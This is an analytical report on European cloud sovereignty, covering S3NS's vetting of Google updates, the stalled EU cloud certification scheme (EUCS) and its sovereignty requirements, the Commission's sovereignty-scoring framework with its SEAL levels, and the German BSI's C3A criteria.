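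Thales mentions widespread encryption but doesn't say who holds the keys. SecNumCloud doesn't allow Google to have any technical means of obtaining the data, so Google should not have usable keys. S3NS may well have them, though, so customers who want to keep S3NS from reading their data should ask who holds the keys.

Google's main remaining influence is through updates. S3NS intercepts each one and sends it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data. Automated tools take apart the compiled program, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install the update where customers can use it.

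S3NS also has access to Google's source code, the readable instructions from which a program is built. Checking the compiled program as well is useful because Google may not have built it from the source code it shared. But a hidden function triggered only by a particular customer's data might do nothing in quarantine. Thales reports an average of five million updated components a year, or about 25,000 per employee, so people can examine only a tiny fraction by hand.

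Even so, few organisations check their suppliers this carefully. Strubel pointed out that S3NS examines Google's updates much more closely than French ministries and companies examine Microsoft's, which are installed on their computers almost automatically.

Nobody has given a figure for how long S3NS could run without Google. Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Strubel how long a cloud service could operate without updates, but Strubel did not give a number. He did say that about 50,000 software flaws are published each year and that attackers exploit some of them the same day. S3NS could perhaps use the source code to fix the most urgent flaws itself, but its 200 people could hardly replace Google's engineers for long. A customer that needs a plan for losing Google's updates should decide how long it would run without them and test whether it can move out in that time.

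### Bleu: the same idea with Microsoft

Bleu, a venture of Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, applies a similar model to Microsoft's services. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Bleu was awaiting qualification, which was expected in the first half of 2026. On 30 April, Strubel told the inquiry that S3NS was the only qualified "hybrid" cloud, the usual term for a French operator combined with American technology, so Bleu had not qualified by then. Its later status is unclear, and buyers can check ANSSI's current list before relying on that forecast.

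The S3NS decision does not guarantee that Bleu will pass. ANSSI would have to examine Bleu's shareholders and administrators, and how far Microsoft's software can work without Microsoft's staff and systems. Google and Microsoft build their clouds differently, so an arrangement that works for Google's updates might not work for Microsoft's.

### Are hybrid clouds sovereign enough?

Critics argue that hybrid clouds only look French. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale before S3NS qualified, a deputy warned that S3NS and Bleu would still depend on American technology. The deputy argued that official approval would reassure buyers and lead them to choose these clouds over fully European ones, increasing France's dependence on American companies.

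Strubel rejects the distinction between hybrid clouds and other clouds because all of them use some foreign technology. For example, Cloud Temple's qualified platform runs OpenShift, made by the American company Red Hat. Strubel also sees a benefit in Europeans learning to operate and analyse American systems, although ANSSI does not set out to promote this.

How much a provider depends on foreign suppliers still matters, however. If Google stopped cooperating, S3NS would lose the supplier of its entire cloud system. Outscale builds its own cloud management software from open-source components and has no single foreign supplier for it, though it would still need chips and other parts from abroad. NumSpot runs on Outscale's infrastructure and, according to Haddad, uses no licensed software in its development.

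Miltin distinguishes three kinds of dependence, which describe the risks more usefully than the word "hybrid" does. Legal dependence means a foreign authority can compel the provider to disclose data. Operational dependence means outsiders control the staff and access rights behind the service. Technological dependence means a customer builds its systems on proprietary software and formats, and each addition makes leaving more expensive. He told deputies that the first hybrid qualification had shifted the debate towards technological dependence and the risk of service interruptions.

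S3NS addresses concerns about operations well and concerns about disclosure fairly well, since Google does not run the machines. It addresses dependence on Google's technology much less well. SecNumCloud requires a contract clause that lets customers recover all their data, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. But a customer that has written its programs for Google's services may still have to rewrite them to run them on a French cloud.

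The fear that hybrids will crowd out French providers is harder to assess. OVHcloud, NumSpot, Ecritel and Free Pro all announced qualifications after S3NS, so its approval did not stop rivals from qualifying. They had probably begun the process long before, though, and a qualification does not guarantee sales. The market is still small. Public bodies bought €84 million of cloud services through UGAP, a state purchasing body, in 2025, up from €52 million in 2024. Octave Klaba, OVHcloud's founder, told the inquiry that European providers would need billions in public orders to reach the necessary scale. With so little public spending, one large ministry's choice of S3NS could noticeably reduce a French competitor's income.

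### The Health Data Hub

The Health Data Hub, a state platform that gives researchers access to French health data, shows how slowly an existing system can change clouds. It began on Microsoft's cloud. In November 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised to move it off Microsoft within two years, but it was still there when the deadline passed.

The SREN law made the political promise a legal duty. A government reply published by the Assemblée nationale lists the Hub among the bodies the law covers, so the Hub did not need to be one of the six bodies in the decree. If the Hub relied on the exemption for existing projects, the 18-month limit would depend on when a suitable French service became available. If the limit ran from the decree's entry into force on 17 April 2026, it would end in October 2027.

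Setting up the software on a new host would probably be harder than copying the records. Researchers analyse data on the platform itself, so the new host must supply analysis tools as well as storage. The Hub would have to rebuild any tools that depend on Microsoft's services and test them before researchers could rely on the results.

A move also costs money beyond the new host's fees. The Hub might have to pay for two platforms while its staff transfer the data and check that nothing is missing. Strubel told the inquiry that European replacements are seldom free or perform as well as the services they replace, and would probably cost more. He regards the extra expense as an investment.

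## Why did the EU cloud scheme stall over sovereignty?

EUCS stalled because EU governments could not agree on whether its highest certificate should exclude cloud providers under foreign control. ENISA wrote the first draft in about a year, and the argument about foreign law has taken up most of the six years since.

### How does a scheme become EU law?

*EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025), written for the German think tank cep, describes the single procedure that the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created for all EU cybersecurity certificates. The Commission starts by asking ENISA for a scheme, as it did for cloud services on 9 December 2019. ENISA drafts the requirements and the methods for checking them. A group of national certification authorities gives an opinion, which ENISA must consider but need not follow. The Commission then adopts the scheme, without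 a vote in the European Parliament, through an implementing act, which is an executive rule that fills in the details of an existing law.

Member states vote on the scheme in a committee of their representatives. Approval takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the text or reaches no majority either way, the Commission has to amend it or go to an appeal committee. A rejection there is final. If the appeal committee reaches no majority either way, the Commission may adopt the scheme, but it would then be imposing it on governments whose own authorities have to supervise it.

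Although certification is voluntary, adopting a European scheme has legal consequences. National schemes that cover the same services lose their effect on a date the Commission sets, although certificates already issued stay valid until they expire. A European scheme with weaker rules on foreign law could therefore replace at least part of France's SecNumCloud. The Act allows national schemes that serve national security, but EU judges interpret that term narrowly, as protection against threats to the state itself, so the exception might not cover hospital records and trade secrets.

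EUCS certification is formally voluntary, but it could also become compulsory for some customers. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for critical sectors, a member state may require energy companies, banks, hospitals and many others to use certified services. The Commission may do the same for categories of organisation if it finds their security inadequate. A provider that could not reach the required level would then lose those customers.

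### What did ENISA take from Germany and France?

ENISA based the "substantial" level of EUCS on C5:2020, and nobody seems to have objected much. *Building Resilience?*, Bauer's paper for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, reports that the Commission asked ENISA to add immunity requirements to the "high" level, and that ENISA openly said they followed the design of France's SecNumCloud. These requirements went into a separate part of the draft, Annex J.

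ENISA replaced the 24 and 39 per cent shareholding caps in SecNumCloud's requirement 19.6 with a ban on "effective control" from outside the EU, and referred to EU merger law for the meaning of control. An American investor with 30 per cent and no special rights would exceed the French cap, but might pass under Annex J if a European majority shareholder could always outvote it. An investor with 15 per cent and a veto over the business plan could fail under both. Because the test was whether an outsider could steer the company, even if it never had, assessors would have had to study shareholder agreements as well as share registers.

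ENISA's description of the most sensitive data also closely resembled the one in the French "cloud at the centre" doctrine, including the kinds of harm a breach might cause.

### How did the drafts change?

In the December 2020 draft, ENISA called the scheme a "technical tool" and ruled out restrictions on where providers keep data or which law applies to them. The draft required providers to disclose both and, at the "high" assurance level, to document where their support staff worked.

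Sources differ on when immunity requirements first appeared. Eckhardt and Hoffmann date them to a May 2023 draft, but Bauer describes Annex J in a paper that uses data from November 2022 and seems to predate that draft. An earlier version had therefore probably circulated by the end of 2022. In the version Bauer describes, a provider needed its global headquarters in the EU to reach the "high" level.

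In the May 2023 draft, ENISA split the "high" level into two evaluation levels, CS-EL3 for business-critical data and CS-EL4 for the most sensitive data, and kept the ownership rules only for CS-EL4. It justified the control rule as a way to "mitigate the risk of non-EU interfering powers undermining EU regulation, norms and values". The August 2023 draft, which Politico leaked, kept the immunity requirements. In March 2024, ENISA removed Annex J and merged the two upper levels again.

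| Subject | December 2020, "high" | May 2023, CS-EL3 | May 2023, CS-EL4 | March 2024, "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data location | Disclose | Offer at least one option entirely within the EU | EU only, with narrow exceptions for support | Disclose |
| Provider's seat and control | No rule | No rule | Global headquarters in the EU; no effective control from outside | No rule |
| Foreign government requests | Disclose the applicable law | Assess the risk; promise by contract to consider only requests under EU or national law | The same, plus technical and organisational measures to enforce the promise | Disclose the applicable law |
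| Staff who can see customer data | Disclose support locations | In the EU, or supervised by vetted staff who are | The same, with support normally from the EU | Annex J rules removed |
| Law and courts for the contract | No restriction | An EU member state's | An EU member state's | An EU member state's |

CS-EL3 was less open to American providers than the table suggests. A hyperscaler could have offered European data centres and supervised its foreign engineers, but it would also have had to promise customers that it would consider only requests made under European law. A valid American warrant would then have forced it to break either its contract or American law. C5 avoids this conflict because it accepts requests with any valid legal basis.

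The contract rule that survived into the 2024 draft gives little protection against foreign orders. It lets a customer in Lyon sue its provider in a European court under European law, but it does not bind an American judge who orders the provider's parent company to produce files.

### Who wanted what?

France was the main supporter of immunity requirements, and Bauer names Italy and Spain as its allies. They argued publicly that the most sensitive European data should be subject only to European law. They also argued that other states might copy SecNumCloud with variations, which would fragment the single market by leaving providers with different ownership rules in each country. France also had a commercial interest, since providers that already met its rules could have met the European ones with little trouble and used the certificate to sell abroad.

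Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands set out the opposing case in a joint paper, which the Washington technology think tank ITIF quotes at length in its article *France's “Sovereignty Requirements” for Cybersecurity Services Violate WTO Trade Law*. The three governments wanted to pursue sovereignty through general laws such as the Data Act, after a study of the economic effects, and they worried about small companies and trade agreements. They accepted that national security could justify rules on data location in specific circumstances.

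ITIF adds that the "D9+", a group of twelve digitally minded states, had raised concerns with the Commission. ITIF's list of members includes Spain, which Bauer counts among France's allies, so membership does not reliably show what each government wanted.

Germany's position shifted after 2021, when it joined France, Italy and Spain in an informal paper on immunity from non-EU law. In September 2022 several German ministries jointly asked the Commission to consider a political discussion of the requirements. They did not oppose the rules, but France could no longer treat the matter as settled among the large states. The four signatories of the 2021 paper have more than half of the EU's population, so no scheme can win a qualified majority against all of them. But to pass one they would need eleven more states, which was already difficult with Germany's full support. Germany has since put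 its autonomy criteria in C3A rather than with the security criteria in C5, which suggests that it now prefers to keep the two subjects separate.

American providers opposed the rules mainly through trade associations. In May 2024, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and twelve other associations called for quick adoption of EUCS without sovereignty requirements. In June, 26 industry groups told member states that the earlier rules discriminated against Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 26 included the Association of German Banks and a European federation of payment institutions, so not all of them spoke for American companies.

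Large customers objected for their own reasons. The Confederation of German Industry (BDI) expected "high" to become the standard in practice, because regulators and business partners would ask for it. It expected this to leave European industry with fewer providers, at least for some years. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, said that large cloud providers made their operations more resilient. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a new law for the financial sector, also lets supervisors inspect foreign suppliers without excluding them.

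On the other side, European companies including Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Airbus publicly asked in April 2024 for the sovereignty requirements to be restored. The telecoms companies sell cloud services and stood to gain, but Airbus is mainly a customer. The views of smaller customers are less clear. In a 2024 survey by the German digital association Bitkom, just under 60 per cent attached great importance to data centres in Germany or the EU or to a provider from a trustworthy country, while 97 per cent valued performance. Eckhardt and Hoffmann conclude that demand for strict sovereignty rules is an open question.

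### Is exposure to foreign law a security risk?

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, argued in July 2024 that exposure to foreign law is a security issue. A patient whose records reach a foreign government loses the same confidentiality whether a spy stole them or a court ordered the provider to hand them over. Under the March 2024 draft, a provider could no longer use even the highest certificate to show that it was protected against such orders. The CNIL asked ENISA to restore the criteria for immunity from foreign law as an option for the most sensitive personal data. It also expected these criteria to encourage European cloud services for AI, and noted that American providers had benefited from their own government's cloud programme.

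Critics reply that sovereignty rules could make data less secure. Customers would lose access to some of the most experienced security teams. Extra data centres and staff would give attackers more targets, and providers might share less information about threats across borders. If only a few companies met the rules, a flaw in one of them could affect a large share of Europe's sensitive systems.

The two sides are partly concerned with different threats. A French provider with a small security team may protect data better from an American court but worse from a criminal gang. Which threat matters more depends on the data, which favours an optional level over a general rule.

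Opponents had reason to fear the option, though, because any government could use NIS2 to make it compulsory and the scheme could not prevent that. A guarantee in EU law that only a short list of uses would ever need CS-EL4 might have done more to win over the Dutch and the Irish than further changes to Annex J.

Annex J would have had the same gap as SecNumCloud. Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who points out that a European provider with business in the United States may still receive American orders. The rules would at least have made such orders harder to enforce.

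### Could the Commission have adopted ownership rules?

Eckhardt and Hoffmann find nothing in the Cybersecurity Act that limits schemes to technical matters, although opponents often claimed that the Act allows only technical criteria. Immunity requirements also serve one of the Act's security objectives, which is to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure. But the Act repeatedly refers to standards and technical specifications, and Eckhardt and Hoffmann doubt that independence from foreign law counts as a "security functionality" of a cloud service.

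Their main objection is to the Commission deciding the matter by implementing act. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the legislator must settle the essential elements of a subject itself, and that the Commission may not use such an act to make political choices between conflicting interests. A rule that shuts the largest providers out of the top level could change the European cloud market and provoke trade partners. Eckhardt and Hoffmann therefore think at least mandatory rules on headquarters, control and data location need a proper law, with a vote in Parliament and an assessment of their effects. The Dutch government had made a similar point in 2021.

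Supporters can answer that the scheme is voluntary. The Commission would only be defining a label, and a provider that fails CS-EL4 could still sell to any customer that does not ask for it. This argument is weakened by the fact that the label was designed for uses that governments would probably regulate. Still, the legal problem grows with the number of customers who must use the label, so a narrow CS-EL4 might have survived a challenge. No court has decided the question, because the Commission never adopted the rules.

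This argument has probably had more influence than the others. Both sides could accept it, because a government could support sovereignty and still say that a certification scheme was the wrong place for sovereignty requirements.

### Would the rules break trade law?

ITIF, whose corporate supporters have included large American technology companies, wrote about SecNumCloud in spring 2022, but most of its argument would also apply to Annex J. The argument relies on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty. The EU promised under GATS to open its computer services market and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own, and it has told the WTO that cloud computing counts as a computer service.

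ITIF argues that requiring data to be stored and processed in the EU amounts to a quota of zero for services supplied from abroad. The WTO ruled against such a quota after the United States blocked internet gambling from Antigua. ITIF also argues that the rules put foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage, and notes that only four companies, all French, had qualified for SecNumCloud at the time.

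A third claim, that France may not treat German providers better than American ones, is less convincing. GATS has an exception for economic unions that probably covers preferences within the EU.

The EU's defence would depend on exceptions in the treaty. States may take measures necessary to protect privacy or public order, but a rule is not necessary if a less restrictive one would reasonably achieve the same aim. An American lawyer would suggest customer-held encryption keys as the less restrictive option, and the EU could answer that they offer limited protection for data in constant use and against a shutdown.

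WTO rules also make an exception for essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that it could examine whether such an emergency existed. In 2022, another panel found no such emergency that justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The initial case against Annex J would be strong, but its outcome would be uncertain because no panel has yet ruled on the privacy exception.

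A WTO case might never be resolved, because the United States has blocked the organization's appeal system for years. ITIF accepts this and recommends that Washington threaten a case while preparing countermeasures against French and European services. Bauer estimates that EU exports worth up to $12 billion a year could face retaliatory tariffs. Irish and Dutch finance ministers probably gave that threat more weight than the wording of the treaty.

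France has pointed out that the United States restricts the cloud services its own government uses. At the highest level of FedRAMP, the American programme for approving these services, providers must keep the data within American jurisdiction. ITIF replies that FedRAMP covers federal agencies, not private companies, and Bauer notes that it has no ownership cap, so the German company Siemens could qualify. The comparison therefore supports a European rule on where government data is kept, but gives much less support to a ban on foreign owners that might extend to banks and power companies.

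### How much would exclusion cost?

*The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements*, another ECIPE paper, by Bauer and Lamprecht, gives the largest published estimates. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, paid for both ECIPE studies. Bauer and Lamprecht take the CS-EL4 rules from the 2023 drafts and vary the number of critical sectors that must follow them. They then estimate how much output the EU would lose as these sectors give up existing cloud capacity and future growth in capacity and productivity.

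| Sectors covered | Annual GDP loss after about two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | €610 billion (3.9%) | €572 billion (3.6%) |
| Medium | €317 billion (2.0%) | €555 billion (3.5%) |
| Narrow | €29 billion (0.2%) | €537 billion (3.4%) |

After two years, the loss is much smaller when fewer sectors have to comply, as one would expect. The five-year figures are very odd. The loss in the narrow scenario grows about nineteenfold, while the loss in the broad one shrinks slightly. The five-year loss is therefore nearly the same whether the rules cover a few highly critical uses or a large part of the economy. In Bauer and Lamprecht's country tables, France gains slightly from narrow coverage after two years, but after five it loses €92 billion a year.

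This pattern suggests that most of the long-term loss comes from an assumption shared by all three scenarios, perhaps a general slowdown in productivity that depends little on who must comply. The size of the loss is also hard to believe. Eckhardt and Hoffmann put the whole European cloud market at about €87 billion in 2022, so the narrow scenario would cost more than six times that amount every year, for rules that apply to a small part of the market. Cloud services can be worth more to customers than they pay for them, but a loss so much larger than the market needs strong evidence.

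Bauer and Lamprecht also assume that exclusion means losing access to the most advanced technology. That assumption is weaker now that S3NS offers Google's technology under French control, in a service qualified under rules much like those of Annex J. Their estimates do not appear to include any benefit from the disclosures or shutdowns that the rules might prevent.

The direction of the argument is still sound. American providers hold most of the European market, and Bauer cites figures showing that European providers' share fell from 27 to 13 per cent in five years even as their revenue grew by 167 per cent. If customers had suddenly been required to switch, they would have competed for scarce capacity and paid more for it. Small countries without a large provider of their own would probably have suffered most. The two-year estimate for narrow coverage, €29 billion, is the most plausible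 of the six, but it equals a third of the 2022 market and is better read as an upper limit.

As a compromise, Bauer proposed that the top level admit providers from countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate or that have signed international principles on government access to data. France was never likely to accept these conditions, because American companies could have met them.

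### What did the Commission propose in 2026?

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Act. The proposal, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (COM(2026) 11), acknowledges that the first scheme under the old system took nearly five years to arrive, partly because of debates about data sovereignty. Certification would stay voluntary, and companies could use certificates to show that they comply with other EU cybersecurity laws. The Commission considered making certification compulsory for essential organisations but decided against it.

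The Commission proposes that ENISA should normally have twelve months to deliver a draft scheme. That deadline would have made almost no difference to EUCS, because ENISA published its first draft about a year after the request and the delay came later. The proposed time limits for the national authorities' opinion and for submitting the scheme for adoption are more relevant, but governments could still disagree about foreign ownership.

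More importantly, the European Commission now describes certification as "technical cybersecurity assurance" and deals with other risks elsewhere. A separate part of the new Act covers suppliers in critical sectors. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, list high-risk suppliers controlled by that country, and restrict the use of their products in critical infrastructure. Mobile networks would have three years to remove these suppliers' equipment from their key systems.

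This part of the Act seems aimed far more at Chinese equipment makers than at American cloud providers. Designating the United States would be a drastic step because so much European computing depends on it. The Commission relies on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to address ordinary exposure to American law.

The separation is also incomplete, because certification bodies could not certify 5G products from high-risk suppliers, however well the products did in testing. Ownership would still affect who gets a certificate for 5G products, but the rule would come from another part of the law, and ENISA would not have to write it.

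The new arrangement meets the legal objection, since Parliament and the member states would vote on sovereignty openly. It also gives the Dutch, Irish and Swedish governments much of what they asked for. France gets a law that may protect sensitive data across the EU, but must give up on a single certificate for both security and sovereignty. The same governments still have to agree on the content of the law.

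Neither law was in force in early December 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported on 30 November that member states had dropped the designation of risky countries from the new Cybersecurity Act, although Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure.

EUCS remains a draft, and its last known version dates from March 2024. The Commission plans to resume work on it and could in principle put the technical text to a vote under the 2019 Act without waiting for the new laws. But France has good reason to resist a vote until the sovereignty law is assured of passing, because a technical EUCS could displace parts of SecNumCloud before an EU measure had replaced SecNumCloud's protection against foreign law.

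## How do Germany and the Commission measure sovereignty apart from security?

With EUCS stalled, the European Commission and the BSI each wrote separate criteria for sovereignty. The Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 to choose cloud services for the EU's own institutions. The BSI published C3A (Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy) on 27 April 2026 for cloud customers in general. Neither text is law, but public buyers can make either a condition of a tender.

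### What does the Commission measure?

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives:

| Objective | What evaluators consider, for example | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Where the provider's decision-making bodies are, and who finances it | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act | 10% |
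| Data and AI | Whether only the customer controls access to the encryption keys | 10% |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign vendor | 15% |
| Supply chain | Where the hardware and software come from | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards and open-source licences | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Whether EU teams can monitor and patch the service | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy use and the reuse of equipment | 5% |

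The Commission includes the last objective because scarce energy or raw materials could also make a cloud hard to keep running.

For each objective, the service receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, entirely under non-EU law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and outsiders still have exclusive control.
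- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but outsiders have indirect control and the service depends on them in important ways.
- SEAL-3: outsiders have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: control is entirely in the EU, and the service has no critical dependency outside it.

These levels are separate from the assurance levels of a cybersecurity certificate and from the four Union assurance levels in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act.

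Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a buyer sets a minimum Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL) for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. The June 2026 implementation guidance defines a service's overall level as the lowest it reaches on any objective. The weighted score only helps to rank the remaining bids.

The guidance contains 43 questions for bidders, nine of which concern the companies behind the service. Another 19 apply separately to each technical layer, such as storage, networking or user account management, so that a foreign component in one layer is harder to overlook.

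### How can an average hide a weakness?

To calculate the score, evaluators divide a service's points on each objective by the maximum, multiply the result by the objective's weight and add up the eight figures.

Suppose provider A has European owners and mostly European technology, but an American court could order it to hand over European customers' files because it also has a large American business. It scores 10 per cent on the legal objective and 90 per cent on each of the other seven. Provider B does business only in the EU and scores 100 per cent on the legal objective. It buys more of its technology abroad and has fewer specialists, so it scores 75 per cent on the other seven.

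| Invented provider | Legal objective (weight 10) | Other seven objectives (weight 90) | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of points = 1 | 90% of points = 81 | 82 |
| B | 100% of points = 10 | 75% of points = 67.5 | 77.5 |
| A, after moving its American business to a separate company | 50% of points = 5 | 90% of points = 81 | 86 |

Provider A loses only nine points for failing on law and still scores higher than B. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that A was more sovereign.

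A minimum level prevents this. If the evaluators put A at SEAL-1 on the legal objective and the tender requires SEAL-2, the buyer rejects A before comparing any scores.

However, the minimum has to be high enough. According to the guidance, a provider can reach SEAL-2 on law by isolating the service in separate entities, though some exposure to measures such as export controls may remain. In the last row of the table, A has done this and halved its legal weakness, so it passes and again ranks above B. A buyer whose main worry is foreign law would have to require SEAL-3 on that objective.

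The European Commission gave the legal objective a low weight because its procurement procedure already contained significant safeguards on jurisdiction. A city council that copied the weights without those safeguards would give foreign law less importance than the Commission intended.

*No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025), a statement by the European cloud providers' association CISPE, compares sovereignty to organic food. A product is either organic or it isn't. CISPE also objects that an average of weighted averages leaves room to hide "inconvenient truths". The example of A and B supports this objection to the score. But CISPE does not discuss the minimum levels, which matter more because they determine who stays in the competition.

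### Who won the first tender?

The Commission announced the winners on 17 April 2026. EU institutions can buy cloud services worth up to €180 million from them over six years. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) gives these results:

| Winner | Partners and technology | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom, Luxembourg | OVHcloud and CleverCloud, with their own technology | SEAL-3 |
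| STACKIT, Germany | Its own technology | SEAL-3 |
| Scaleway, France | Its own technology | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus, Belgium | S3NS, Clarence and the AI company Mistral, with Google technology | SEAL-2 |

SEAL-2 was the minimum. European companies lead all four winning groups, and the three that rely on their own technology reached the higher level, although CISPE had predicted that most European providers would probably score lower than foreign hyperscalers.

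The Proximus group only just met the Commission's minimum even though S3NS, one of its members, has France's SecNumCloud qualification, probably because S3NS depends on Google. The European Commission describes a SEAL-2 service as one that would keep running if it lost access to the underlying technology, but would no longer receive updates and security patches. S3NS would be in roughly that position if it lost access to Google's technology. ANSSI accepts this dependence as long as S3NS can operate autonomously, whereas the Commission's evaluators can give the service a lower level because of it.

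The SEAL-3 results also call for some caution. On the legal objective, the guidance describes SEAL-3 as complete insulation that guarantees non-EU law does not apply. Yet the Ontario court's order against OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary came only a month before the tender began. The service OVHcloud offers with Post Telecom may be well separated from its Canadian business, but evaluators in Brussels cannot guarantee that a foreign court will not try to apply its own law to it.

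The Commission admits that SEAL-4, the top level, is unrealistic for now because Europe depends on imported chips and other hardware. It suggests relaxing that level temporarily to distinguish better between providers, especially on their exposure to hostile takeovers. It also found that checking bidders' declarations about themselves took a lot of work, and wants more standardised questions and evidence.

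### How does C3A differ?

The BSI turned the Commission's broad factors into criteria that an auditor can check. Bitkom's *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026) warns that vague definitions lead to inconsistent or subjective evaluations, and the BSI's criteria should reduce that risk.

C3A covers six of the Commission's eight areas: strategic, legal, data, operational, supply chain and technology sovereignty. According to arc42's *C3A*, a summary of the first version, the BSI left out security because its other publications cover it, and the environment because that is outside its remit. A provider must already meet C5:2026, so C3A supplements a security audit.

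Customers choose the C3A criteria that suit their use of the service. They can add stricter "additional criteria", and for some subjects they can choose between an EU version and a German one. Bitkom favours this flexibility and would reserve the higher levels of assurance for clearly defined security-critical uses. But "meets C3A" means little unless the buyer knows which criteria the provider met.

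Three criteria show how specific the catalogue is:

| Criterion | Basic or EU version | Additional or German version |
|---|---|---|
| SOV-3-02, encryption keys | For infrastructure and platform services, the customer can manage keys outside the provider's systems, or the provider offers an equivalent | The same applies to finished software |
| SOV-4-01, staff | Everyone with physical or remote access to the provider's operating equipment is an EU citizen and lives in the EU | They must also live in Germany |
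| SOV-4-09, disconnection | The service keeps running securely when the provider cuts its network connections to places outside the EU. The provider has a written procedure, tests it at least once a year and records the results | The provider gives its documentation to the security authorities where the data centre is, if they ask |

The staff criterion is stricter than SecNumCloud, which regulates where administrators work but not their nationality. An American with no EU citizenship would fail SOV-4-01, but a dual French-American citizen would apparently pass, even though American authorities could summon them.

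The disconnection test is useful because it requires a provider to demonstrate, rather than just promise, that its service can run while disconnected. A German company that operates Microsoft's software, for example, would have to cut its links to Microsoft and show that customers could keep working. The test exempts customers' own connections, so an embassy in Tokyo could stay online throughout.

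However, a test lasting a day or a week provides little evidence of how a cloud would handle a separation lasting a year. Thomas Caspers, the BSI's vice president, told heise online that offerings such as Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud cannot run completely decoupled for years. In an interview for SAP's *From Policy Debate to Practice*, he said the BSI's scenarios require a minimum level of operation over an "extended period", but did not say how long. SAP has an interest here because it runs Delos, a cloud for German authorities built on Microsoft technology, and the BSI drew on experience with Delos when it wrote C3A.

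The BSI also sets a requirement for wartime. If Germany declares a state of defence under its constitution, the provider must be able to hand over operations, along with the necessary materials and staff, to the federal authorities.

C3A has no legal force of its own, but Caspers expects it could become the benchmark for the federal administration. Lawmakers could also make it compulsory, as they did with C5 in health care.

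### What do the BSI and ANSSI agree on?

On 17 November 2025, five months before C3A appeared, the two agencies issued a joint statement on cloud sovereignty. According to ANSSI's summary (2025), they share a concern that dependence on non-European technology can put confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure at risk. They want to build on the Commission's framework and develop compatible criteria and compatible ways to check them. A provider could then reuse much of its evidence in both countries and save the cost of a second assessment.

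heise online's *German-French Digital Summit* points out that in the agreement the agencies promised a joint approach only "where possible". Their predecessors had planned a common "European Secure Cloud" label nine years earlier, but the two countries still run separate schemes.

The heads of the agencies also stressed different concerns. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, emphasised uninterrupted operation and effective control over sensitive data, while Strubel cited both extraterritorial law and dependencies. Plattner had recently set out how authorities might store less sensitive data in American clouds, and parts of the European open-source community criticised her for it.

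ANSSI and the BSI differ more in their catalogues than in their statements. ANSSI applies the same ownership caps and supplier rules to every SecNumCloud provider, while the BSI offers a range of criteria to choose from and relies more on the customer to decide how much foreign influence is acceptable.

According to Germany's digital ministry, BMDS (2026), a Franco-German initiative will bring together organisations from both countries to develop a shared framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. The two governments also published a joint paper on digital sovereignty on 17 June 2026.

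### Does C3A keep American law out?

CISPE's main criticism of the BSI framework concerns subcontractors, according to heise online's *Criticism of BSI framework*. The main provider must be under European control, but a subcontractor only needs its registered main branch in Germany or the EU. A European company could therefore meet the criteria while renting its machines from an American hyperscaler's German subsidiary, whose parent company is subject to the CLOUD Act.

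C3A requires providers to analyse the risk of such access once a year, but CISPE found no duty to reduce the risks they identify. CISPE adds that the analysis covers only information that customers create and leaves out account data and technical records. The BSI's location criteria do cover account data, but knowing where records are stored does not prevent an American parent company from retrieving them.

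This is CISPE's strongest objection, because a foreign court can act through a foreign-owned subcontractor. Customers can reduce the risk by choosing the criterion on external keys, though this gives much less protection to data in constant use.

CISPE also thinks C3A is too demanding for small companies. Providers must keep a daily copy of the source code in the EU and have their own systems for building the software, so that they can repair it in an emergency. CISPE argues that no medium-sized European company has the bargaining power to get proprietary code from a global software maker. A project such as Delos, backed by SAP and Microsoft, could manage this, so the criteria would favour clouds built on American technology.

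That is convincing for small firms that resell proprietary software, but less so for those that use open-source software, because they can copy the code without permission. They would still need engineers to maintain it.

Another criticism, that C3A contains nothing to help customers move to another provider, is only partly right, because the BSI put portability into C5:2026, which a provider has to meet anyway. As a critic, CISPE also has an interest of its own, since it issues badges for sovereign and resilient clouds.

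Luise Kranich, who heads technology strategy at the BSI, defended the agency's approach, saying that complete self-sufficiency is neither possible nor desirable and that the BSI wants to make dependencies controllable. She also defended showing the draft to American companies, arguing that if they had said they could meet the criteria, the BSI would have known the criteria were not strict enough.

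Her answer is reasonable on dependence in general, but it does not address the rule on subcontractors. A customer that fears American legal orders still has to find out who owns each subcontractor and whether that subcontractor can read the customer's data.

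## What would the proposed EU sovereignty levels require?

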